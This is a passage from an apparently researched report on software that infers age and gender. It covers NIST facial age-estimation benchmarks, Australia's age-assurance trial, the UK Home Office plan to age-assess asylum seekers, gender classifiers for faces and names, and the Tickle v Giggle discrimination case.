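Here w is the share of the population at each age i, p is the chance that someone of that age tries to get past the check, and FPR is the share of them who succeed. NIST says it assumes that 60% of 17-year-olds would try and only 1.1% of 13-year-olds, so older teenagers should affect the result most. But the published figures match NIST's age-by-age rates only if a 14-year-old counts about twenty times as much as a 17-year-old, which is what the formula for p gives as printed. For Idemia's June 2025 algorithm at a challenge age of 25, NIST lists 0.3%, but the weights described in its text give about 1.5%. With those weights, Yoti's July 2025 figure rises from 1.6% to about 5.4%. The fall from 6.9% to 0.3% described earlier, for a challenge age raised from 22 to 31, comes from the same series and makes the software look safer than it is.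 The age-by-age rates don't have this problem.

### Sex and region of birth

The table gives the share of 17-year-olds that each of three algorithms estimated to be 25 or older, with the highest and lowest shares among the twelve groups.

| Algorithm | All groups | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, June 2025 | 1.9% | 7%, women born in West Africa | 0%, men born in East Africa or Eastern Europe |
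| Czech Technical University, June 2024 | 14.8% | 46%, women born in East Africa | 3%, men born in Eastern Europe |
| Dermalog, January 2025 | 15.2% | 31%, women born in Eastern Europe | 5%, men born in West Africa |

The samples behind these rates are small, and NIST puts the margin of error at two percentage points for the 7% and five for the 46%. The broad differences are still far too large to be due to chance.

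Idemia's and the Czech university's algorithms follow the most common pattern, mistaking African girls for adults most often and Eastern European boys least often. Dermalog's algorithm reverses the regional difference, mistaking Eastern European teenagers for adults more often than African teenagers. A chatbot company therefore can't use the same regional correction for every algorithm, and switching suppliers could shift the errors from one group of teenagers to another.

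The difference between the sexes is more consistent. For people aged 18 to 30 in the immigration photographs, Yoti's first entry had an average error of 4.7 years for women and 3.2 for men, and its July 2025 entry reduced these to 3.4 and 2.8. NIST found higher error for women almost everywhere in both 2014 and 2024, and says the reasons are unknown. Its test did not measure the effect of makeup, a plausible cause. One exception to the pattern is an algorithm from Viante.AI, a company in the United Arab Emirates, which had an average error of 4.3 years for young men and 3.5 for young women.

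Average error combines overestimates and underestimates, although they call for opposite corrections. An overestimate can let a 17-year-old girl into a service meant for adults, while an underestimate can mean a 30-year-old woman has to show her passport.

### Cameras and glasses

Most of the figures so far come from photos taken in immigration offices, where an official controls the light and the applicant takes off any glasses, and few selfies are taken under those conditions. NIST (2026) describes its border photos as frequently off-angle and poorly lit, which seems much closer to a picture taken on a laptop in a bedroom. Yoti's chief executive argues that mugshots are the best match for a phone selfie, which may be right for good recent phones.

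Some algorithms make many more errors on the border photographs than on the immigration ones. At a challenge age of 25, Yoti's July 2025 entry passed 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 in the immigration photographs and 19.7% in the border ones. The rate for an algorithm from Jumio, an American company, rose from 8.8% to 42.9%, while the rate for Idemia's June 2025 entry rose only from 0.9% to 1.3%. Hanaoka and colleagues have not worked out how much of the increase in errors comes from blur, exposure or the angle of the head.

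Glasses have a less predictable effect. Four of the first six algorithms made larger errors when people wore them, sometimes overestimating age and sometimes underestimating it. A chatbot company could reasonably ask users to take off their glasses and face a window, so that selfies are taken in conditions closer to those in which the software works well.

### A challenge age of 25, worked through

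Suppose a chatbot company sends 1,000 people of each age from 17 to 20 to a selfie check with a challenge age of 25. Anyone the software estimates to be 25 or older gets the adult version immediately, and everyone else has to show ID. At the rates NIST measured on the immigration photographs, the results would be as follows.

| True age | Idemia: passes on the selfie | Idemia: must show ID | Yoti: passes on the selfie | Yoti: must show ID |
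|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 19 | 981 | 67 | 933 |
| 18 | 30 | 970 | 87 | 913 |
| 19 | 57 | 943 | 159 | 841 |
| 20 | 102 | 898 | 242 | 758 |

The check serves its main purpose, since nearly all the 17-year-olds are asked for an ID proving their age, which they can't honestly provide. But the selfie step makes almost no difference to 18-year-olds, because 97% of them still have to show a document when the check uses Idemia's software.

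Even a perfect algorithm would stop everyone aged 18 to 24, so a better one would not help them. Among adults aged 18 to 71, with equal numbers at each age, this group covers seven of the 54 years, or 13%. Idemia's algorithm stopped 14.0% of adults. Yoti's stopped only 9.2%, fewer than a perfect one would, because it overestimated the ages of some young adults. It also overestimated the ages of more of the 17-year-olds.

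This is a problem for a company that uses selfies to correct an age predictor's mistakes. The adults wrongly flagged as minors are probably often the youngest ones, because a 19-year-old student asks about coursework and keeps similar hours to a 17-year-old. A selfie check with a challenge age of 25 can't clear most of these young adults. It works much better for a 40-year-old teacher whom the predictor has mistaken for a pupil.

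The company could lower the challenge age, but more 17-year-olds would then pass, and how many depends on the software. Keeping the share of 17-year-olds who pass below 10% requires a challenge age of 22 with Idemia's algorithm and 24 with Yoti's. Keeping it below 1% requires 26 and 30. The usual challenge age of 25 is a convention, and whether it is too low or higher than necessary depends on the algorithm and on how many 17-year-olds the company is willing to let through.

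*FATE*, a conference presentation by Hanaoka (2025), describes a different way to cut the errors. NIST gave some algorithms an earlier photograph of the same person, along with the person's age when it was taken. Idemia's average error fell from 3.0 years to 2.0, and Yoti's from 3.0 to 2.6. The earlier photograph helps because it indicates whether the person tends to look old or young for their age. However, a chatbot company using this method would have to obtain or keep a dated photograph of the user, whereas one attraction of a selfie estimate is that the operator can delete the picture straight away.

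### Newer results and the gaps between groups

The software is improving quickly. At a challenge age of 25, Idemia's August 2024 entry passed 2.4% of 17-year-olds, and its June 2025 entry passed 1.9%. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest rate in NIST's update of 15 May 2026 was 1.7%, from a new Dermalog algorithm. The margin of error is one percentage point either way, so Dermalog's lead over Idemia's June 2025 entry could be chance. Dermalog's own January 2025 entry passed 15.2%. If that rate and the new one measure the same thing, as they appear to, the improvement is too large to be chance.

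Gaps between groups are shrinking too. In the May 2026 results, the Slovak company Innovatrics brought its average error for both men and women born in East Africa below 3.5 years, the level at which NIST marks a result in yellow. Cognitec, a German company, reduced its error for East African women. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February an algorithm from the American company ROC had the lowest error yet for South Asian women, 2.5 years. In April 2025, Hanaoka reported errors ranging from 1.8 years for Eastern European men to 3.3 for East African women.

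An update to an algorithm can lower its error rate for one group but not for another. Neurotechnology, a Lithuanian company, made the algorithm that passed 84% of 17-year-old men born in West Africa. Its next version, in July 2024, passed 10% of them. The rate for East Asian men rose from 36% to 37%, which made them the male group with the highest rate.

Whether a gap between groups has narrowed can also depend on how it is measured. NIST publishes a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every group has the same error rate. Between June 2024 and May 2025, the Czech Technical University reduced the rate at which its algorithm wrongly passed 17-year-old women born in East Africa from 46% to 15%. The rate for Eastern European men fell proportionally more, from 3% to 0.3%, so the Gini coefficient rose from 0.50 to 0.60. Hangzhuo AIlu's algorithm has a much lower coefficient,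 0.13, because it passes between 34% and 68% of 17-year-olds in every group. A regulator that looked only at the coefficient would prefer this algorithm despite its high error rates.

The difference between the sexes remains for at least some software in the 2026 results. In the May update, an algorithm sold as Onfido wrongly stopped 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men. Software that gives women higher age estimates would stop fewer of them, but it would also pass more girls.

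No algorithm leads on every measure. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reports that Idemia had the lowest average error in October 2024. By April 2025, it was third. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) finds that the rankings still shift with the ages, groups, image resolution and threshold that a buyer cares about, so the overall leader may not be the best choice for a company that runs a chatbot for teenagers in Lagos.

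### The Australian trial

Australia commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial before its ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing company, ran the trial and published the results in 2025. It tested working products on volunteers, including school students, whereas NIST tests prototypes on archived photographs. The trial concluded that age checks could work in Australia, though no single method suited every service. Facial estimates were less accurate for older adults, non-white users, and women and girls close to the age limit. The agreement with NIST on sex and ethnicity supports both findings because the two tests used different people and cameras.

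An age limit of 16 is harder to enforce from a face than a limit of 18. Rijo reports that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has said far fewer products can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old than can tell a child from an adult. A seven-year buffer is also of little use at 16, because everyone who looks under 23 would have to show a document, and many 16-year-olds have none. NIST now reports average error for ages 13 to 16 separately, and Yoti had the lowest in the July 2025 results, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*.

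### Cheating, retries and guesses from behaviour

NIST's age estimation test does not cover attempts to fool the software, including disguises, makeup and attacks such as holding up a picture of somebody else. A 15-year-old who wants the adult version of a chatbot may try all of these, so a real service also depends on checking that a living person is in front of the camera, which NIST's test does not include.

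The evaluation also leaves out repeated attempts. If each selfie independently had Yoti's 6.7% chance of passing, a 17-year-old who tried ten times would have about a 50% chance of passing at least once. The true chance is probably lower, because part of the error repeats across photos of the same face. But expression, glasses and lighting all change the estimate, and a teenager can vary them on purpose. Limiting retries would help, though it would also block adults who had taken a bad picture.

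Neither test measured ChatGPT's age predictor. NIST's evaluation covers only faces, and the Australian trial ended before OpenAI turned the predictor on. An equivalent test for chat histories would be much harder to set up. NIST used photographs that government offices had already collected alongside dates of birth, but no public archive pairs millions of private conversations with their writers' verified ages. OpenAI could assemble part of such an archive from the accounts of users who have proved their age, and let an outside laboratory run the predictor on it without releasing the conversations.

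## Age estimation of asylum seekers in the United Kingdom

Many people who cross the English Channel in small boats have no passport to prove their age. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, plans to start using facial age-estimation software in 2027 on some of those who say they are children. Ministers have announced the plan, so this inference is less hidden than a chatbot's, but the person being assessed has little power to refuse or contest it. A 16-year-old wrongly judged to be an adult can end up sharing a bedroom with adult strangers, or in detention.

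### Where the software comes in

Immigration officers accept many asylum seekers' claimed ages. When they doubt that someone is under 18, and the person has no valid documents, they make an "initial age decision" from appearance and demeanour. The Home Office guide *Facial age estimation* (2026), published on 29 May, allows officers to treat the person as an adult only if two of them independently judge that appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest someone "significantly over 18". If they are unsure, they must treat the person as a child and refer the case to a local authority, whose social workers often carry out a fuller assessment.

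Officers use the software when an asylum seeker's age is in doubt, so they don't use it on anyone they already accept as a child. It estimates an age or age range from one photograph within seconds. Officers compare the estimate with their own judgement and make the final decision.

The guide leaves out much of what would determine how the software affects a real case. It suggests that the software could work with a challenge age but doesn't specify one. It also doesn't explain what officers should do when the estimate contradicts their judgment, or whether a person may decline the photograph or see the result. In a written answer published by the UK Parliament, the government promised guidance on the "appropriate weighting of the results".

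A challenge age also works differently at a border, because an asylum seeker whose estimated age is below it usually has no ID to show and goes to social workers instead. A full local authority assessment can take six to eight weeks, and an asylum seeker who is in fact an adult may spend that time living among children.

The Home Office first hoped to have the software in use during 2026. According to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), a minister said the choice of supplier was delayed because testing took longer than expected. The £322,000 contract went to Akhter Computers, which will use an algorithm from Cognitec, one of the developers in NIST's tests.

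### What the tests found

The Home Office has called its results promising but has not published them. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*, the department refused a freedom-of-information request for its April 2025 test report, arguing that officials needed a "safe space" for debate. Lighthouse, a non-profit investigative newsroom in the Netherlands, obtained a leaked copy and analysed it with WIRED and The Independent.

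Officials tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images of people whose ages they knew. Most were visa and residence-permit photographs, and a smaller number showed asylum seekers. Only about 500 people had photographs from their first encounter with officers, which is when the software would be used. Lighthouse Reports found that those pictures were "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people.

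The report focuses on the best-performing supplier, which it doesn't name. On average, that supplier's software estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. It was less accurate for females than for males, and its average error for men and boys from Sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups. For Sub-Saharan girls under 18, the average error was 4.6 years, and an overestimate of that size would classify a 14-year-old as an adult.

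The Independent's *Home Office knew AI age checks for migrant children were flawed* (2026) reports that one in 20 estimates for someone aged 17 and a half fell outside the range from 14 to 22.5. The middle of that range is about nine months above the true age. If the errors fall evenly on either side, the software puts roughly one such teenager in 40 above 22.5, so a cut-off in the low twenties would avoid most cases of classing these teenagers as adults, at least on good photographs. Officials knew this, but warned in their report that a cut-off of 25 would class a "large" number of adults as minors.

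Cognitec was among the seven suppliers, though nobody outside the project knows whether it was the best one. Lighthouse therefore examined NIST's published results for Cognitec's April 2026 algorithm. With a cut-off of 18, the algorithm classed more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults in the immigration-office photographs and more than two-thirds in the border photographs. Across all four of NIST's photograph sets, it classed more than half of 16-year-olds born in West Africa as adults, compared with fewer than a quarter of those born in Eastern Europe. The difference between the sexes was less consistent, with girls misjudged more often in the office photographs and boys more often in the border ones.

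Raising the cut-off from 18 to 24 makes children from every group less likely to be misjudged as adults, but the risk falls proportionally most for Eastern Europeans. A West African 16-year-old is more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to count as an adult when the cut-off is 18, and more than ten times as likely when it is 24. The higher cut-off would still misjudge far fewer West African children, so this wider gap is a poor reason to keep the cut-off at 18. However, the remaining mistakes would disproportionately affect African children.

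Cognitec told Lighthouse that its bias is low compared with algorithms of similar accuracy and that such differences often come from image quality. Both points may be true, but they don't help the Home Office much, given whose faces it wants to scan. In 2025, 36% of the people whose ages officials questioned came from Sub-Saharan Africa, and less than 2% were European. Most of the children are also close to 18. The Home Office's *How many people claim asylum in the UK?* (2026) reports that 83% of unaccompanied children who claimed asylum in the year to June 2026 were 16 or 17.

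### What a wrong decision costs

A child whom officers class as an adult goes into adult asylum housing and through the adult procedure. According to *Classified Before Heard*, a legal analysis for the Refugee Law Initiative (Jha, 2026), local authorities' duties to house and care for children then no longer apply in the same way. No responsible adult accompanies the child to the asylum interview, and officials give the child less benefit of the doubt when they judge whether the story is credible.

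*AI and Age Assessments*, a commentary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, cites the government inspector's 2025 findings that children wrongly judged to be adults had to share rooms with unrelated men, spent time in immigration removal centres, or suffered abuse. EIN, an immigration-law information service, reports that 14 of the children in one study of wrong age decisions spent time in adult jails. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, interviewed "Jean", a central African boy who said he was 16. Border officials told him he was too tall for that, recorded his age as 26, and sent him to live with hundreds of adults.

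Officers can also cause harm by accepting an adult as a child, because he may then go to a school or a children's home, where he could endanger the children.

Nobody can appeal against an initial age decision. A person who disputes one can ask a court for judicial review, which usually requires a lawyer, or ask a local authority's social workers to reassess their age. In June 2026 the Home Office issued *Standard Operating Procedure Age concern referrals*, which tells staff how to refer claims from people in its asylum housing who say they are children. By the time such a claim is referred, a child wrongly treated as an adult is already living with adults.

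Asylum seekers' incentives to complain are the reverse of ChatGPT users'. A minor mistaken for an adult at the border has every reason to protest, while an adult mistaken for a child has none. Records of overturned decisions therefore provide a good deal of evidence about minors mistaken for adults, but very little about adults mistaken for minors.

### How officers do without it

Officers already get many ages wrong, so any judgement of the software has to start with their record. Jha cites a study by three charities that counted more than 1,300 children wrongly assessed as adults between January 2022 and June 2023. The table gives three sets of more recent figures for people who were first treated as adults and later had their ages reassessed.

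| Source of the cases | Reassessments decided | Found to be children |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's sample of decisions from 2023–24 | 29 | 22 (76%) |
| Referrals to 85 local authorities, 2025 | 1,454 | 755 (52%) |
| Home Office statistics, July to December 2025 | 572 | 326 (57%) |

The second row comes from the Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity for refugees and trafficking survivors, as cited in EIN's *Home Office releases asylum age dispute statistics*. The third row is based on the Home Office's *How many people have their age assessed?* (2026).

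Officials, mostly at the border, classed 1,885 people as adults in the last six months of 2025. Of these, 326 (17%) were later found to be children, 377 were still waiting for a decision, and 936 had no further assessment on record. The Helen Bamber Foundation warns that the number of children could reach 700, which would happen if nearly everyone still waiting turned out to be a child. These figures don't give the officials' error rate, because people who really are children are more likely to seek a second assessment.

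Even the 17% can't be compared with Cognitec's results. It is the share of people classed as adults who were children, whereas NIST measures the share of children whom the software classes as adults. The Home Office figures can give a rough minimum for that second share. Officials assessed 3,720 people for the first time in those six months and did not class 1,835 of them as adults. If all 1,835 were children, and the later assessments were right, officials had classed at least 15% of the children as adults. The true share is higher if some of the 1,835 were adults, or if more children are among the undecided cases.

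With a cut-off of 18, Cognitec's algorithm appears to do worse than officers, misjudging more than a third of 16-year-olds even on good photographs. A fair comparison would use a higher cut-off, because officers are looking for people well over 18. Officers also judged a harder group of children, those who looked old enough for somebody to doubt their age. The published figures don't show whether the software would do better than officers on average with a cut-off of 22 or 23, or whether it would still do worse on Eritrean girls.

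### The argument over assistance

The government replies to critics that the software only assists officers. In its statement to Lighthouse, the Home Office said the tool "does not replace or overrule human judgement" and that officials will always treat people as children when their age is uncertain. It also points out in its guide that no method can establish an exact age without documents. The record of unaided officers makes this a serious argument. Local Government Lawyer reports that the inspector criticised a "lack of curiosity" among officers and their department about decisions that others had overturned. An algorithm's errors can at least be measured in advance. If one had estimated Jean's age at 17, an officer who thought he was 26 would have had a reason to hesitate.

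That benefit depends on what officers do when they disagree with the tool's estimate. A Human Rights Watch researcher told Lighthouse that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over one's own judgement, is well established and makes the promise of human control little comfort. Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* adds that tools introduced as advisory often come to be treated as authoritative. No one has published a measurement of either effect among British immigration officers, so the size of the problem is unknown.

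The present rule protects children by requiring two officers to reach the same view independently. If both see a software estimate of 24 before they decide, their views are no longer independent, and one error by the software can mislead them both. Officers could avoid this by recording their judgements first, but the guide doesn't require it.

The software also looks at much the same evidence as the officers. In an open letter reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *UK* (2026), 63 organisations argue that violence, malnutrition and months of travel make refugee children look older. The leaked Home Office report noted that such ageing seemed to affect accuracy, but could not separate its effect from that of the poor quality of the first photographs. If the letter is right, a worn face will mislead both the officer and the software, and the officer will be more confident in the mistake because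 the two estimates match. The letter goes too far in claiming that software can't work on these children unless developers have trained it on them, because a test on such children would show whether it works, whatever the training data contained.

The same groups want to see the government's assessments of how the plan would affect equality and data protection. The Home Office had not released them when the letter went out in June, and in October Foxglove, the non-profit that co-ordinated the letter, was still asking the public to demand them through its campaign page *Email Shabana Mahmood*. The government has also lost the support of former advisers through its secrecy. It disbanded its scientific committee on age estimation days before announcing the plan in July 2025. One member, the medical statistician Tim Cole, told The Independent that the technology is "hideously inaccurate" and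 that the Home Office had turned down his offer of a statistical review. Another, the forensic geneticist Denise Syndercombe-Court, does not object to the technology in principle but has seen no evidence that using it would be fair and proportionate.

Some critics would accept a limited role for age estimation. According to EIN, the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium wants independent validation first, and says the estimate should never be the sole or decisive ground for treating someone as an adult. The Home Office has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to review its reports on testing and trials. The review is useful, but it can't supply data that the trials failed to collect.

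### Evidence that would decide it

The most informative trial would compare officers' decisions with and without the software. In each disputed case, two officers would record their judgements separately, then see the estimate and decide again, still giving the asylum seeker the benefit of the doubt. Researchers could then count how often the estimate changed a decision, and in which direction. A second set of cases, chosen at random, would have no estimate, because officers may judge less carefully when they expect one.

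Someone would then have to establish the true ages. Documents that turn up later are the best evidence. Most other cases would have to rely on assessments by social workers, who can also be wrong and should not see the software's estimate. The researchers would need to follow up everyone in the trial, including those who never challenge the decision, because current statistics miss any child who gives up.

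The trial would have to report both errors, and it would need far more than 500 people photographed on arrival. If only 50 of the 500 were girls from Sub-Saharan Africa, and officers misjudged 15% of them, the margin of error on that rate would be about ten percentage points.

The software should also have to outperform a simpler remedy. The Helen Bamber Foundation wants the Home Office to bring back the rule it used between 2019 and 2021, under which officers could treat a person as an adult only if they thought the person was over 25. That rule needs no camera and could be tested on a third group of cases.

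## Gender guessed from faces and names

No document can settle everyone's gender the way a birth record can settle a disputed age. Some people live as a gender other than the one on their birth certificate, and some are neither men nor women. Most software that guesses gender offers only two answers. It can fail because it misreads a face or because neither answer is right.

Two studies of facial software, from 2018 and 2019, made these failures widely known. Vendors have since changed or withdrawn the tested products, so the studies' error rates can't be used to judge products on sale in 2026.

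### Faces the software misread

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard set of test photographs and 86.2% of another. A company's software could therefore score well on either set while doing badly on darker-skinned people. To address this, they assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, roughly balanced by gender and skin type. They graded skin on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, and ran the portraits through three commercial gender classifiers. The table gives the software's error rate for each group.

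| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

All three classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, although their overall accuracy was between 88% and 94%. To check whether poor photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were sharp and the members' skin tones varied, and they still found the gap.

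The vendors improved quickly. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same portraits through updated software in August 2018. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and the smaller company Kairos, which the first study had not tested, misclassified the gender of 31.4% and 22.5% of these women. Developers can evidently narrow this kind of gap, for instance by training on more varied faces, and they seem to do so faster once someone publishes their results. But the three vendors knew which portraits to expect, so their software may have improved less on ordinary selfies.

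### People with no right label

In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker examined ten commercial services and tested five of them on seven groups of 350 Instagram portraits each. The correct answers were the hashtags people had put on their own pictures, such as #transwoman or #nonbinary. On average, the services that classified gender were right for 98.3% of cisgender women and 97.6% of cisgender men (people whose gender matches the sex registered at their birth). They were right for 87.3% of transgender women, 70.5% of transgender men, and none of the people who called themselves agender, genderqueer or non-binary.

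The figures for cisgender people are based on the tags #woman and #man, which some transgender people also use. CU Boulder's announcement, *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019), states that such systems misclassify transgender people more than a third of the time. That is true only of the worst result, in which one service labelled 38% of transgender men as women.

More training photographs might have helped the classifiers label some of the transgender men correctly, but not the non-binary people, because the classifiers could return only "male" or "female". Adding a "non-binary" label would not help much either, since non-binary people have no common appearance for a classifier to learn.

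In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes argued that the whole project of automatic gender recognition is flawed. Keyes reviewed the research literature and found that nearly all of it treated gender as binary, and most of it as fixed and physical. Under those assumptions, if the software labels a transgender woman a man because she looks masculine on camera, its developers would record the answer as correct. Keyes objects that such software denies transgender people's identities wherever it is installed, and makes misgendering (treating someone as a gender they are not) routine and hard to contest.

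Defenders of guessing gender usually argue that nobody can measure discrimination against women without knowing who the women are. *Gender Shades*, for example, sorted parliamentarians into men and women by their names, titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", and appearance. The paper acknowledged that two categories leave people out, but without the categories it could not have shown that the software worked poorly for darker-skinned women.

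The reply justifies labels in research, where an error about one person may barely change a total. It is a weaker justification for software that acts on a guess about someone it deals with directly, especially if the software could ask. In the documentation for Rekognition, its face-analysis service, Amazon similarly advised customers to use the gender labels for aggregate statistics and not for decisions about an individual's rights, privacy or access to services.

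Other vendors went further. Google's image-labelling service stopped tagging people as "man" or "woman" in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would remove gender, age and emotion from its face-analysis service. These changes come close to what Scheuerman and his co-authors wanted. According to SciTechDaily, they would like companies to stop classifying people by gender and use descriptions such as "long hair" or "make-up" instead.

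A chatbot that accepts photographs doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels, so its developer can't prevent it from guessing gender by deleting the gender labels. When a user asks what is happening in a picture, the chatbot may write "a person with long hair" or "she". Writing "she" is a guess about the person's gender, even though the user didn't ask for one.

### Names

A name is often the first thing a chatbot learns about a user, from the account or the end of a pasted email. Commercial tools that guess gender from names mostly count. Genderize.io looks up how many people with a given first name its records list as women and as men, and returns the likelier gender with a probability. If a share p of a name's bearers are women, the best any tool can do with the name alone is

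highest possible accuracy = max(p, 1 − p)

If 55% of people with a given name are recorded as women, a tool that guesses gender from the name alone can be right about at most 55% of them, however much data it has. The right guess also depends on the country, because Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany.

The accuracy of guessing gender from a name varies a great deal with the name's origin. *Agentic Username Suggestion and Multimodal Gender Detection in Online Platforms* (2025) cites earlier work in which the leading tools were over 98% accurate on German names but could fall below 82% on East Asian ones. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that two tools, Genderize.io and Namsor, disagreed on 3.48% of the English names and 13.16% of the Persian names written by language models. In a manual check of 200 Persian names, Genderize.io was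 right on 95% and Namsor on 86%.

Gender is even harder to guess from Chinese names. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested 10,000 of them. Genderize.io assigned a gender to 79.3% of the names and was right for 70.4% of those. When the researchers specified that the names were Chinese, its accuracy rose to 73.7%, but it assigned a gender to only half of them. On the most ambiguous names, every tool's accuracy was between 50.9% and 52.0%, little better than chance and a few points below the theoretical limit of about 55%.

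The researchers preferred the setting without a country because it labels far more names, which suits a study that needs large numbers. For a chatbot, avoiding errors matters more than labeling more people. Genderize.io would mislabel about 2,350 of the 10,000 people without the country and about 1,300 with it. A chatbot loses almost nothing by leaving more people unlabeled, because it can write to them just as well without guessing their gender.

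These gaps also weaken the case for using such tools to measure discrimination. *The Legibility Gap* (2026), a study of recognition for scientists of different genders and cultures, inferred the scientists' genders with four tools and treated the tools' agreement as evidence that its findings did not depend on any single one. But it reports that at least three of the four recognised far fewer Eastern names than Western ones, and tools that share a weakness can agree while being wrong about the same people.

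Language models can also guess gender from names, without a database lookup. *Comparative analysis of automatic gender detection from names* (Domínguez-Díaz et al., 2024) tested two now-old models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, on 5,779 full names. With the best prompt, each was right on about 96%, compared with 93% for the commercial tools Namsor and Gender-API. About 61% of the names in the wider collection were European and only 5% African, so the average is weak evidence of accuracy for users in Lagos. The researchers also excluded 1,297 names whose owners' gender was unknown, and these may well have included some of the hardest to classify.

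The average also does not show that GPT-4o misclassified women more often than men. It took 93 of 3,811 men for women (2.4%) and 131 of 1,968 women for men (6.7%). The study's own measure of gender bias was close to zero because it compares the total numbers of men and women in the results, where the two kinds of mistake largely cancel out.

The more worrying result for a chatbot is that the models rarely declined to guess. GPT-4o left only one of the 5,779 names unclassified, partly because the researchers had asked for a one-letter answer, man or woman. But when they asked for a probability, ChatGPT nearly always gave 0.99 and otherwise 0.75. Namsor's probabilities were more useful. When the researchers ignored guesses with a probability of 0.55 or less, they left just over 5% of the names unclassified and cut the error on the rest from 7.0% to 4.8%.

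### Tickle v Giggle

Giggle for Girls, an Australian social app for women, used software that guessed gender from faces to decide who could join. Its founder, Sall Grover, blocked a transgender woman whom the software had admitted. The resulting lawsuit lasted until September 2026.

Roxanne Tickle downloaded the Giggle app in February 2021. After surgery, she had obtained a Queensland birth certificate that records her sex as female. To register, she gave a phone number and took a selfie, which gender-detection software from Kairos checked and accepted. Kairos's classifier had performed badly on darker-skinned women in 2018. According to the Federal Court of Australia's appeal judgment, *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), Giggle had deliberately set the software below its maximum reliability so that it would err towards letting women in.

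The evidence at trial put the software's accuracy at 94%. Even if it was that accurate for both men and women, it would still have let men into the app. Grover testified that between 50 and 5,000 people a day tried to join. Suppose 4,500 men and 500 women applied in one day. The software would admit 270 of the men and 470 of the women, so more than a third of the new members would be men. It would also turn away 30 women, who would see a message telling them to try again, and Giggle would not be notified that they had been refused.

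Giggle therefore had people check the selfies that the software had passed, including Tickle's. The trial judge at the Federal Court of Australia found that Grover did most of this herself and probably reached Tickle's picture around September 2021, after a months-long backlog. She thought it showed a man and blocked the account.

By her own account, Tickle knew from the start that Giggle would assess her selfie, so the inference was not silent. Giggle was much less open about the block. Tickle could no longer post, and when she tried to buy premium features she got the message "User Blocked". Giggle did not deliver messages that blocked users sent through the app. Tickle emailed Grover, who at first apologised and offered to look into it personally. Grover then looked up the selfie, again saw a man, and stopped replying.

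In August 2024 the trial judge ruled that this was indirect discrimination because Giggle had required users to look like cisgender women in their photographs, which put transgender women at a disadvantage. He awarded Tickle A$10,000 but rejected her claim of direct discrimination because she had not proved that Grover knew she was transgender.

Both sides appealed, and on 15 May 2026 three judges replaced that finding with one of direct discrimination, both for excluding Tickle and for refusing to let her back in. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act defines gender identity to include appearance, so the judges held that Grover had discriminated by acting on how Tickle looked, whether or not Grover knew that Tickle was transgender. They reasoned that requiring such knowledge would force people to disclose something private to gain protection, and would excuse anyone who denied that transgender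 women exist as a category. They also rejected Giggle's defence that the app promoted equality between men and women, because promoting such equality does not excuse discrimination on the separate ground of gender identity. They doubled the damages to A$20,000.

Grover asked the High Court, Australia's highest, to hear a further appeal. The court refused on 10 September 2026, which ended the case. It found "no reason to doubt" the lower court's reading of the provisions on equality measures (Watson, 2026, *High Court rejects Sall Grover appeal in long-running gender case*).

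The courts did not need to rule on whether Kairos's software was lawful, because the software had not rejected Tickle. Their reasoning could still matter to a company that lets software refuse people. Since Grover's own ignorance was no defence, such a company could hardly defend itself by saying that its classifier does not identify who is transgender. But the appeal judges relied heavily on Giggle's policy of excluding transgender women. A company with no such policy, whose classifier was merely inaccurate, might instead face a claim of indirect discrimination, and could then argue that its condition was reasonable. The judges also noted that Giggle had not invoked the Act's general exemptions, one of which covers services that only one sex can use.

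In *Not a giggling matter*, a comment on the appeal, the law firm Sparke Helmore warns companies not to assume that a "human in the loop" is enough protection. The warning is fair, because the unlawful exclusion at Giggle came from a human reviewer. Human review can still help people whom software has wrongly refused, but Giggle's reviewers mainly checked people the software had accepted.

The case also shows why a single accuracy figure for gender can be meaningless. Kairos's software was wrong to admit Tickle by Grover's definition of a woman, but right according to Tickle's birth certificate and her own account of herself. Improving the software could not have satisfied both sides, because they disagreed about who counts as a woman.

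### Pronouns, titles and health advice

Most chatbots do not decide who may join a service, and a wrong pronoun usually does less harm than losing an account. It can still do considerable harm to a transgender user who hears the same mistake every day. Chatbots also make far more guesses. If one guessed gender from a million users' names with 96% accuracy, it would misgender 40,000 of them, and people with Chinese names would probably be heavily over-represented.

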